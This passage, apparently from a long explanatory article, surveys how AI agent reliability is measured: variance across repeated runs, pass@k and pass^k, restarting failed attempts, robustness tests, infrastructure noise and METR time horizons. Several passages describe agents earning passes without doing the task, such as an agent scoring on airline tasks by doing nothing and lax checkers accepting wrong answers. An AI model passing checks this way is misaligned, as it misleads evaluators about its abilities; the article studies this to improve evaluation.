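| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
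| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% | 65.0% |

Scores varied about as much as before at temperature 0, even though the model then always picks the most probable next token and should in theory produce identical runs. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in nano-agent, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. Setting the temperature to 0 may therefore change an agent's measured performance without making the results repeatable.

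The run-to-run standard deviation of a configuration's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of two or three points based on one run of each agent.

Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs a fair comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, the number of runs per agent is

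n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a five-point difference takes two runs per agent, a two-point difference takes nine, and a one-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, nine runs each for two agents come to 9,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a test of that assumption, though the test is weak with only ten runs. The calculation also applies only to these 500 tasks. Estimating whether the better agent would also win on a different set of tasks requires splitting the variance into a part due to tasks and a part due to runs.

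The repeated runs also show how each agent reaches its average. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If it had always passed some tasks and never passed the rest, all three figures would have been the same. The agent was between these extremes, passing a core of tasks dependably and a larger group some of the time.

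The scaffold affected the consistency of repeated runs as well as the average pass rate. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 passed 35.4% of attempts in R2E-Gym and 63.8% in nano-agent, a simpler scaffold. Allowing five attempts in R2E-Gym raised its score by 24.9 points to about 60%, close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent. Many of its failures in R2E-Gym were therefore probably due to unreliability rather than inability.

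Bjarnason and colleagues compared transcripts token by token to see how identical starts lead to different results. Pairs of DeepSWE runs in nano-agent first differed at a median of the 5th token with the normal temperature and the 56th with temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make Django's `Paginator` class work with Python's ordinary loops. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more widely and passed.

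This example shows that a trivial difference can come before an important one, but not that the choice of word caused the failure. Almost all pairs of runs differ early, including pairs that end with the same verdict. To find where an attempt goes wrong, researchers have to measure its chance of success along the way.

### Restarting an attempt from the middle

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resume a failed attempt from many points and count how often the agent recovers from each. The agent's chance of success starts at its pass rate on the task and falls to zero by the end of the failed attempt.

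To rebuild the computer's state after a given step, the researchers start a fresh copy of the environment, run the recorded commands in order, and compare every output and changed file with the record. They discard the attempt if anything differs, as it did for about a quarter of attempts. Otherwise, they give the agent the conversation up to that step and let it continue with the steps it has left. They run eight continuations from every fifth or tenth step to get a rough curve. Where the curve falls sharply, they test the steps in between, and they increase the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the largest drop. Analyzing one failed attempt takes 331 continuations on average.

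Shen and colleagues applied the method to mini-swe-agent running Qwen3.6-27B on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In eight initial attempts per task, the agent always passed 77 tasks, never passed 28, and had mixed results on 45. They studied 47 failed attempts, all on tasks the agent had passed between two and six times. In 17 of them, at least half the total drop in the chance of success came at a single step. In the other 30, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps.

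The largest drop in the chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the attempt. In 35 of the 47 attempts it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code, and in 81% of the decisive steps the agent only read something. On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent ran a file search at step 6 and focused on the wrong class. Of the 32 continuations from before that step, 9 passed, but none passed from after it. The agent had made no edit and triggered no error message, so nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. Four language models read the transcripts and marked the first mistake, but they were poor at finding such moments. The chance of success didn't fall at all at 64 of the 95 marked steps tested.

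The curves also show when restarting is worthwhile. For 30 of the attempts, the researchers found a point where restarting with the remaining steps looked clearly better than continuing. They ran 240 such restarts, and 39% passed, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

This is more direct evidence about reliability than a count of passes, because it locates the point where a capable agent lost a particular attempt. The method is also expensive and imprecise. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. In addition, 31% of the continuations ran out of steps, so some of the decline reflects the shrinking step budget rather than a mistake. The method also can't find a decisive step on the 28 tasks the agent never passed, which is where an evaluator would most like to know whether the agent lacks the ability.

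### Newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger agents are steadier than the models in the KTH study, which were well behind the best available. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes the benchmark used in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It has 507 tasks in retail, insurance, travel, banking and consulting. In one task, a hotel guest wants a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the request to the booking and close the support ticket, and the checkpoint inspects the resulting records. Every attempt starts in a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing left over from one attempt can affect another, a condition that the formulas for pass@k and pass^k depend on.

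| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 25.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.91% | 70.02% | 13.81% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.66% | 84.22% | 3.16% |

GPT-5.4 had the best average of the 12 models in Microsoft's comparison. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 tasks, none on 45, and some on the other 334, which are about two thirds of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 had almost the same average, but Kimi passed at least once on many more tasks, while Opus passed every time on four times as many tasks as Kimi did. A developer would prefer Kimi if they can check results and retry, and Opus otherwise.

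*One Success Isn't Reliability* adds later models. Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. Its pass@1 is seven points below GPT-5.4's, but its pass^20 is nearly twice as high. The paper's shortcut for calculating pass^20 gives figures that are somewhat too high, but the error was three points for GPT-5.2 and is unlikely to explain the gap of more than twenty points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4. Other recent models are still inconsistent. Kimi-K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 is 17.60%.

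A similar split appears in work that demands more judgement. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks in industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. The agent analyses factory data in stages, and each stage depends on a check. For example, if the measuring instruments turn out to be unreliable, the agent should stop before analysing the measurements. An attempt succeeds only if every decision to continue, change course or stop is correct. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across the models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

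On this benchmark, GPT-6 Astra looks only slightly more capable than the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but much more reliable. Astra succeeded at least once on 32 tasks and Luna on 31, but Astra succeeded all three times on 28 tasks and Luna on only 17. The difference in reliability is greatest on the 31 tasks where the agent should stop early. Each model got ten of these right at least once, but Astra got all ten right every time and Luna only three.

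Smaller sets of repeated runs also show verdicts changing between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate parts of web pages, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 tasks, but the verdict changed on 17.3% of the tasks, with as many gains as losses. *LEAF* (2026) reran tasks that agents controlling robots had failed. Pairs of new runs gave the same verdict in 54 of 60 cases for Claude Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The paper calls this high reproducibility, though more than a quarter of Sonnet's pairs disagreed.

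Long tasks are one explanation for the instability. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that often takes more than a hundred steps across several applications. Shi and colleagues note that an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of a task's 12 requirements will meet all 12 only 54% of the time. Taking the best of three attempts raised the partial-credit scores of four models by about eight points. Shi and colleagues conclude that many failures come from unstable execution and not only from missing knowledge. The best of several varying scores is always higher than their average, so the gain mainly confirms that the attempts varied.

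Measurements of reliability are also subject to chance. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 attempts could still have a true pass rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports two rounds of repeated runs with a Sonnet model under the same settings. Based on the first round, which covered 87 tasks, about 13 in any 50 would be expected to have varying results. In the second round, which covered 50 of those tasks, 23 did.

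### Pass@k as evidence of capability

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, thinks that most uses of pass@k are misleading. He compares agents to dice. If rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die counts as a pass, the die has a pass@100 of 99.4%, though it fails 95% of the time. A large enough k makes anything with some chance of passing look excellent. But a user who has to try ten times to get one good result will conclude that the product is bad, and a user whose work has several steps needs all of them to succeed.

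Brooker allows exceptions for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and nobody waiting for the result. Others give the exceptions more weight. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need consistency. Yao and colleagues also accept pass@k for programming, where tests can identify a working solution.

Retrying only helps if something can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of an oracle that knows the tests choosing the best of k samples. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the sample with the highest average token probability, so most of the benefit of 100 samples depended on having the tests. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the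 generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate of a real selection method. A company that quotes pass@k for its agent should therefore be able to say how the successful attempt will be identified in practice.

Pass@k often deserves Brooker's criticism as a measure of usefulness. It is easier to defend as a measure of capability, because the twenty-sided die really can roll a 20. But rolling a 20 takes no skill, and an agent can also pass some tasks by luck. If a task has four possible answers, blind guessing has a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Pass@k is good evidence of ability only when passing by luck is very unlikely, such as when an agent has to write a working repair to a large program.

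False passes create a similar problem even on hard tasks, and they need not be as common as with the lax judge described earlier. If the checkpoint independently accepts just 2% of the attempts of an agent that never succeeds, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

With 200 attempts it is 98%. An error rate that hardly matters for a single attempt can produce almost all of a pass@k score. This assumes that errors are independent across attempts. If the 2% came from a few tasks whose tests accept everything, and the tests for all other tasks never accepted incorrect work, pass@50 would remain at 2%. Real test suites probably fall somewhere in between. The same edit will usually get the same verdict, but 50 attempts may produce 50 different wrong edits, and the tests need to accept only one of them for the task to count as solved.

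*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this problem in image-generating models, where the same formula applies. One remedy is to count a task as solved only if at least two attempts pass. In the example above, this lowers the 64% to 26%, still far from the true value of zero. The paper also measures the false-pass rate directly, by grading images against instructions for other images. An evaluator of coding agents could similarly submit edits that are known to be wrong. Reading the transcripts that passed would be more reliable still, and it takes little time when only one or two attempts in 50 have passed.

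These errors matter most when researchers use pass@k to study what training does. Many developers train models by rewarding answers that an automatic checker accepts. It is unclear how much this training gives models new abilities and how much it makes them more reliable at what they could already do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models before and after such training and recommends reporting pass@k for k from 1 to 256, because pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. The trained model would then succeed more often but on a narrower range of problems. For agents, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies the permitted depth of interaction as well as the number of attempts, because an agent may need more steps rather than more attempts. At k = 256, the result for a hard problem can depend on one or two passes, so a few false passes could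 create the appearance of a new ability or hide a real one.

Pass rates also depend on sampling settings. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so a set of 100 is more likely to include a correct one. A low pass@100 at temperature 0.2 may therefore partly reflect a lack of variety in the samples.

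An agent that fails every attempt at a task may still be capable of it. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, its true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With strong models, Anthropic considers a pass@100 of 0% more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. To find broken tasks while building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined every task with a pass rate at or near zero.

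Even when the task and its checkpoint are sound, repeated failure shows only what the agent does under one set of conditions. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice at only 23% of the points where a failed check meant it should stop or change course. When Peng and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions saying that a justified early stop would count as completing the task, this figure rose to 79%, although Astra's accuracy at points where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. The model could already recognise a failed check and act on it, but more attempts with the original instructions would mostly have repeated the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability therefore varies the conditions as well as repeating the runs.

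## Experiments that change the conditions of an attempt

The extra paragraph of instructions in *DMAIC-Bench* showed that the original wording had caused many of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Evaluators can test other parts of a setup, such as the wording of a request or the memory available to the agent, in the same way. They change one condition, keep the tasks and checkpoints fixed, and compare the pass rates.

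This comparison works even when nobody knows the checkpoint's error rates. If the checkpoint accepts correct work at rate s and incorrect work at rate f, and both rates stay the same, any change in the true success rate changes the pass rate by s − f times as much. The two rates therefore move in the same direction as long as s is larger than f.

The comparison can mislead if the new condition also affects the checkpoint. For example, an agent that receives dates in a new format may answer in that format, and the checkpoint may then reject a correct answer. The difference also has to exceed the variation between identical runs, which reached six points on SWE-bench Verified.

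### Reworded requests, faulty tools and new formats

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under several conditions. The newest model was released in May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it.

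The researchers then had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. To test how agents cope with faults, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a problem such as a timeout or a server error. They also changed the format of the data, so that the field `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

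Their main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of attempts at a task that pass, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks

With five attempts, a task can contribute one of three values.

| Passes in five attempts | Contribution to outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every attempt at every task gets a perfect score of 1, because the measure is meant to capture repeatability separately from accuracy. A high score doesn't mean that an agent usually succeeds at the tasks it can do. Scores are also somewhat too high when there are few attempts. An agent that passes half the time should score 0, but with five attempts per task it will score 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all pass or all fail.

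The study's other measures of consistency compare an agent's actions, their order, and the time and money it uses. Robustness is the pass rate under changed conditions divided by the normal pass rate, capped at 1, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.75. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It includes calibration (the agent succeeds about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence) and discrimination (it states higher confidence on the tasks it passes than on those it fails). For safety, a language model reads the transcripts and records how often agents break rules and how serious the consequences could be.

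Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is that the formula gives a small model the highest consistency score on hard tasks that it always fails. Measuring outcome consistency only on the tasks that each model had passed at least once would help to separate these explanations.

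Most models coped well with tool faults and new formats, but many did worse when users phrased the same request differently. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than changes in wording. However, the fault test may have been quite mild. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of tool calls would actually return an error to the agent.

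The rewording test has a different weakness, because a paraphrase can change the task. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent a step. A heavier rewording of a flight booking request, at a level the main results don't use, changes "3 checked bags" to three bags that the passenger will have "with me". An agent that books no checked bags has arguably followed that request. Evaluators need to check that the new wording still leads to the same correct answer before concluding that an agent is sensitive to wording.

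Over the study's 24 months of model releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. The combined score partly depends on whether agents take the same steps in the same order, which may matter to an auditor but not to a customer. The study did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the steadiest models on Microsoft's business tasks.

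### Removing faulty tasks from τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and others had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They also compared results on these 26 verified tasks with results on all 50, which shows how faulty tasks affect each measure.

Accuracy rose significantly for every agent on the verified tasks. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. The researchers explain that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from errors in the benchmark's answer key.

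Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, and the formulas suggest why. Suppose an agent has an average outcome consistency of 0.5 on the 26 sound tasks and always fails the 24 faulty ones. Each faulty task has a consistency of 1 because its outcome never varies, so the score on the full set is (26 × 0.5 + 24 × 1) / 50, or 0.74. Removing the faulty tasks would make the agent look less consistent, with a score of 0.5. Robustness would not change, because tasks the agent always fails lower the pass rate by the same proportion under normal and changed conditions. Real faults are more varied, and an ambiguous instruction could make results less consistent instead. Still, a stable score across repeated runs or different wordings is not evidence that the tasks are sound.

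### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They are responding to the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept this for a model that gets everything right, since it would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident every time. But they expect models to remain far from perfect accuracy because benchmark designers keep making harder tasks. Until that changes, accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one whose failures vary from run to run.

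The range of consistency possible at a given average pass rate can be calculated. As with pass^k, consistency is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and highest when it always passes some tasks and never passes the rest.

| Average pass rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

An accuracy of 60% is compatible with almost any level of consistency, but at 99% there is little room for inconsistency. The objection therefore becomes stronger as a benchmark nears saturation, but only for the conditions that the benchmark covers. An agent could pass 99% of the tasks as written and far fewer when customers describe them in their own words, so there is still a strong case for testing robustness even when consistency is no longer a concern.

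### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Computing resources can unintentionally change a score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic investigated a mismatch between its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments where the agents work. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the recommendation even for a moment, while the system behind the leaderboard allowed temporary overuse.

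Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommendations to no limit. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain.

As resources increased from the strict limit to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1%, but the pass rate did not change significantly. Most of the attempts that had crashed would apparently have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources allowed agents to use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

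One task, `bn-fit-modify`, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics using only Python's built-in library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that take the second approach, and changing the limit may change the ranking. The rankings under tight and looser limits could both be valid, since some users do have small machines.

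The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. When Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, the pass rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the container shuts down, with the two set so that they produce about the same scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended allocation met this criterion.

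### How to count attempts that run out of time

Benchmark designers disagree about whether a timeout is the agent's failure. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 70 questions that professionals had written about spreadsheets. Each attempt was limited to 60 minutes and 200 turns. The paper's pass rates exclude attempts that reached the time limit or failed because of the model's provider. But attempts that reached the turn limit were graded as empty responses, which always fail.

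*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also allows an hour for each of its 110 programming tasks in the Unreal game engine. It reruns attempts lost to infrastructure faults or usage limits. If an agent runs out of time, it tests whatever code the agent has written, and unfinished code will usually fail. A timeout during the tests also counts as a failure.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose an agent passes one of its five attempts at a task and runs out of time on the other four. Its pass rate for that task is 100% under the *GDP.xlsx* rule and probably 20% under the *GameEngineBench* rule. Excluding timeouts makes sense when a slow connection caused them, because they reveal little about the agent. When they happen because the agent is struggling, excluding them removes mostly failures and inflates the score. Anthropic's crashes show that excluding what look like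 infrastructure failures can also inflate it. If 5.8% of attempts crash and all of them would have failed anyway, excluding them raises a pass rate of 50% to 53%.

Missing attempts can also be unevenly spread over the tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that, while they were testing their setup, three models with free access reached their daily quotas after the short tasks but before the long ones. This inflated the models' pass rates by up to 15%. The researchers replaced these models in the main study and recommend that benchmarks report the share of planned attempts that ran to completion. Benchmarks could just as easily report the pass rate both with timeouts excluded and with timeouts counted as failures, which would show how much the rule for timeouts affects the result.

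### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues tested how performance changes as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed attempts. The table gives the results for the simpler scaffold. The scores for the three kinds of work include partial credit.

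| Human time | Pass rate, all tasks | Programming | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Scores for programming fell by half, while scores for document work hardly changed. The time a task takes a person is apparently a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas programming tasks of the same length need 15 to 25.

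Khanal and colleagues present the decline as a loss of reliability and rank models for reliability by their pass rate on the longest tasks. The ranking is useful for choosing a model. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on short tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but Llama passed 54.5% of attempts at the longest tasks and Qwen only 34.3%. However, a pass rate on long tasks mixes capability and reliability just as much as a pass rate on short ones, because the long tasks are different tasks and a model may fail them because they include something it cannot do.

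The paper also finds that success falls faster than a simple model predicts. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of attempts at short tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, its pass rate should be 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it was 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that one error makes further errors more likely. That may be true, but it would not explain the gap, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer attempts leaves more attempts free of errors, which should raise the pass rate above the prediction. A simpler explanation is that long tasks contain harder steps. Some attempts may also have reached the researchers' limits on steps or input tokens (120,000 per attempt).

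A cleaner experiment makes the same kind of task longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measures success at different lengths within three families of tasks. Success fell with length whenever the task was not trivial for the model, and the family of task mattered almost as much as the choice of model. According to the paper, good results at 8 steps are almost no help in predicting results at 32. For example, an agent with an independent 97% chance of getting each step right will complete 8 steps 78% of the time but 32 steps only 38% of the time. This agent can do every step, so its failures on the longer task come from unreliability.

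### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses task length to express capability in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks on which it is expected to succeed half the time. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) explains how it calculates this figure. Models attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, the curve is

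chance of passing = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of passing to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In early 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If β were 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, the 80% horizon would be about 1.2 hours. Epoch AI also argues that requiring higher reliability can shorten a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. METR points out that agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

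Like any average over tasks, an 80% horizon doesn't show whether the agent fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks, even though it looks like a measure of reliability. It also adds little to the 50% horizon, because both come from the same curve. METR tried a version of the model in which β was the same for every AI system, and that version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any of the alternatives. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it can't show that one AI system is steadier than another.

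A few failures on very easy tasks, whether caused by the model or by the benchmark, can also add hours to a model's 50% horizon. METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The original curve had to be shallow to fit the failures on very easy tasks, and the shallow slope lowered the 80% horizon and raised the 50% horizon.

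Many companies need agents that succeed 99% of the time, but horizons at higher success levels are even harder to measure. With the same h and β, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) estimates that a meaningful figure would require around 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of tasks have tests that reject every solution, even a perfect agent passes only 98%, so the measured 99% horizon would be zero for every agent. The same error rate would hardly affect the 50% horizon.

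Measurements of human time are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely changed between human times of 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

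The time horizons of the strongest models are the hardest to measure, because few tasks are long enough for these models to fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The long-run trend is much more certain than any one model's horizon, because an error of a factor of two is small compared with the growth in horizons from seconds to hours.

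### Budgets, scaffolds and what a failure shows

Most evaluations give an agent one scaffold and one budget, and either could be limiting its performance. The effect of changing them is hard to predict. The second scaffold in Khanal and colleagues' study let the model write notes to itself and showed it those notes at every step. No model clearly benefited, though the notes might be expected to help with long tasks. Partial-credit scores on the longer tasks fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small 3.2, while most other models lost 0.03 or less. The researchers suggest that writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the models needed for the work.

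They also recommend dividing long tasks into short ones. On their figures, division alone would not raise the pass rate. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of attempts at short tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 74% of the time, less than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks. Division helps when the scaffold can check each part and retry any that fail.

More computation doesn't always help either. In *GameEngineBench*, GPT-5.5 passed 34.5% of tasks at its "high" reasoning setting and 33.6% at the more expensive "xhigh" setting, a difference well within chance. The best result was 46.4%, for Claude Fable 5 at its maximum setting, which cost $42.20 per solved task, compared with $7.01 for GPT-5.5 at "high". Anthropic's agents on Terminal-Bench, however, clearly benefited from more memory. A larger budget helps when the old limit was causing the agent to fail. Evaluators can check for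 this by raising the limit until the score stops improving.

A fixed budget can also make an agent look less reliable than it is. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computation an agent uses on the same task varies a lot between runs, especially on GAIA, and that Gemini and many Claude models take more actions on hard tasks. They limited each task to 10 minutes for GAIA and 5 minutes for τ-bench. Under limits like these, an agent could use the same sound approach in every attempt and still fail the attempts that take too long.

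A pass tells us more about capability than a failure does. If the checkpoint is sound and luck is unlikely, one pass shows that the agent can do the task, while a failure shows only that the agent did not do it with that scaffold, budget, wording and environment. In *GameEngineBench*, all 11 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting failed the same 43 of the 110 tasks, but each combination made only one attempt per task. The agents were also told not to run the game editor or its automated tests, so they had to write code without seeing the game run. A human programmer under the same restriction would probably fail many of these tasks too.

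More attempts under the same conditions only partly solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent could do a task in a good setup. If the agent is capable, there is a 30% chance that something in the present setup makes success impossible, and if nothing does, the agent passes one attempt in five. A single failure lowers the evaluator's estimate that the agent is capable from 50% to 46%. Twenty failures lower it to 24%, but no number of failures in the same setup can bring it below 23%, because a capable agent also fails every time if the setup prevents success. Twenty more failures in a second setup, with its own independent 30% chance of an obstacle, would lower the estimate to about 9%.

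Safety teams that want to rule out a dangerous ability learn more from trying several scaffolds and budgets than from repeating a single setup many times. But if a task's tests reject correct work, the agent will fail in every setup, and the evaluator will become increasingly confident in the wrong conclusion that the agent lacks the ability. Evaluators can discover this kind of problem only by examining the task and its tests.

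## Audits of tasks and tests

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. A task has task validity if success depends on the ability it is meant to test, and outcome validity if the verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. The researchers examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

The audits' best-known example of poor task validity is an agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. The passes are defensible, because leaving the database unchanged is the right response to a forbidden request, but the agent never looked up a ticket or read the rules.

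OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had a problem with outcome validity. Daniel Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* explains that some OSWorld tasks use real websites. One site had dropped a page element called `search-date` that the check looked for, so the check rejected correct work. Relying on outdated versions of websites lowered agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests web browsing, an agent passed after answering "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey that takes 63 minutes.

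Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items based on 17 benchmarks that leading developers use. Some items concern the task. Designers should clear leftover data between attempts, prevent the agent from accessing the answers and provide a program that solves each task. Other items depend on the type of checkpoint. For example, a text match should accept equivalent wordings but reject an answer that lists every possibility. A third group covers what to report when designers cannot fix a fault.

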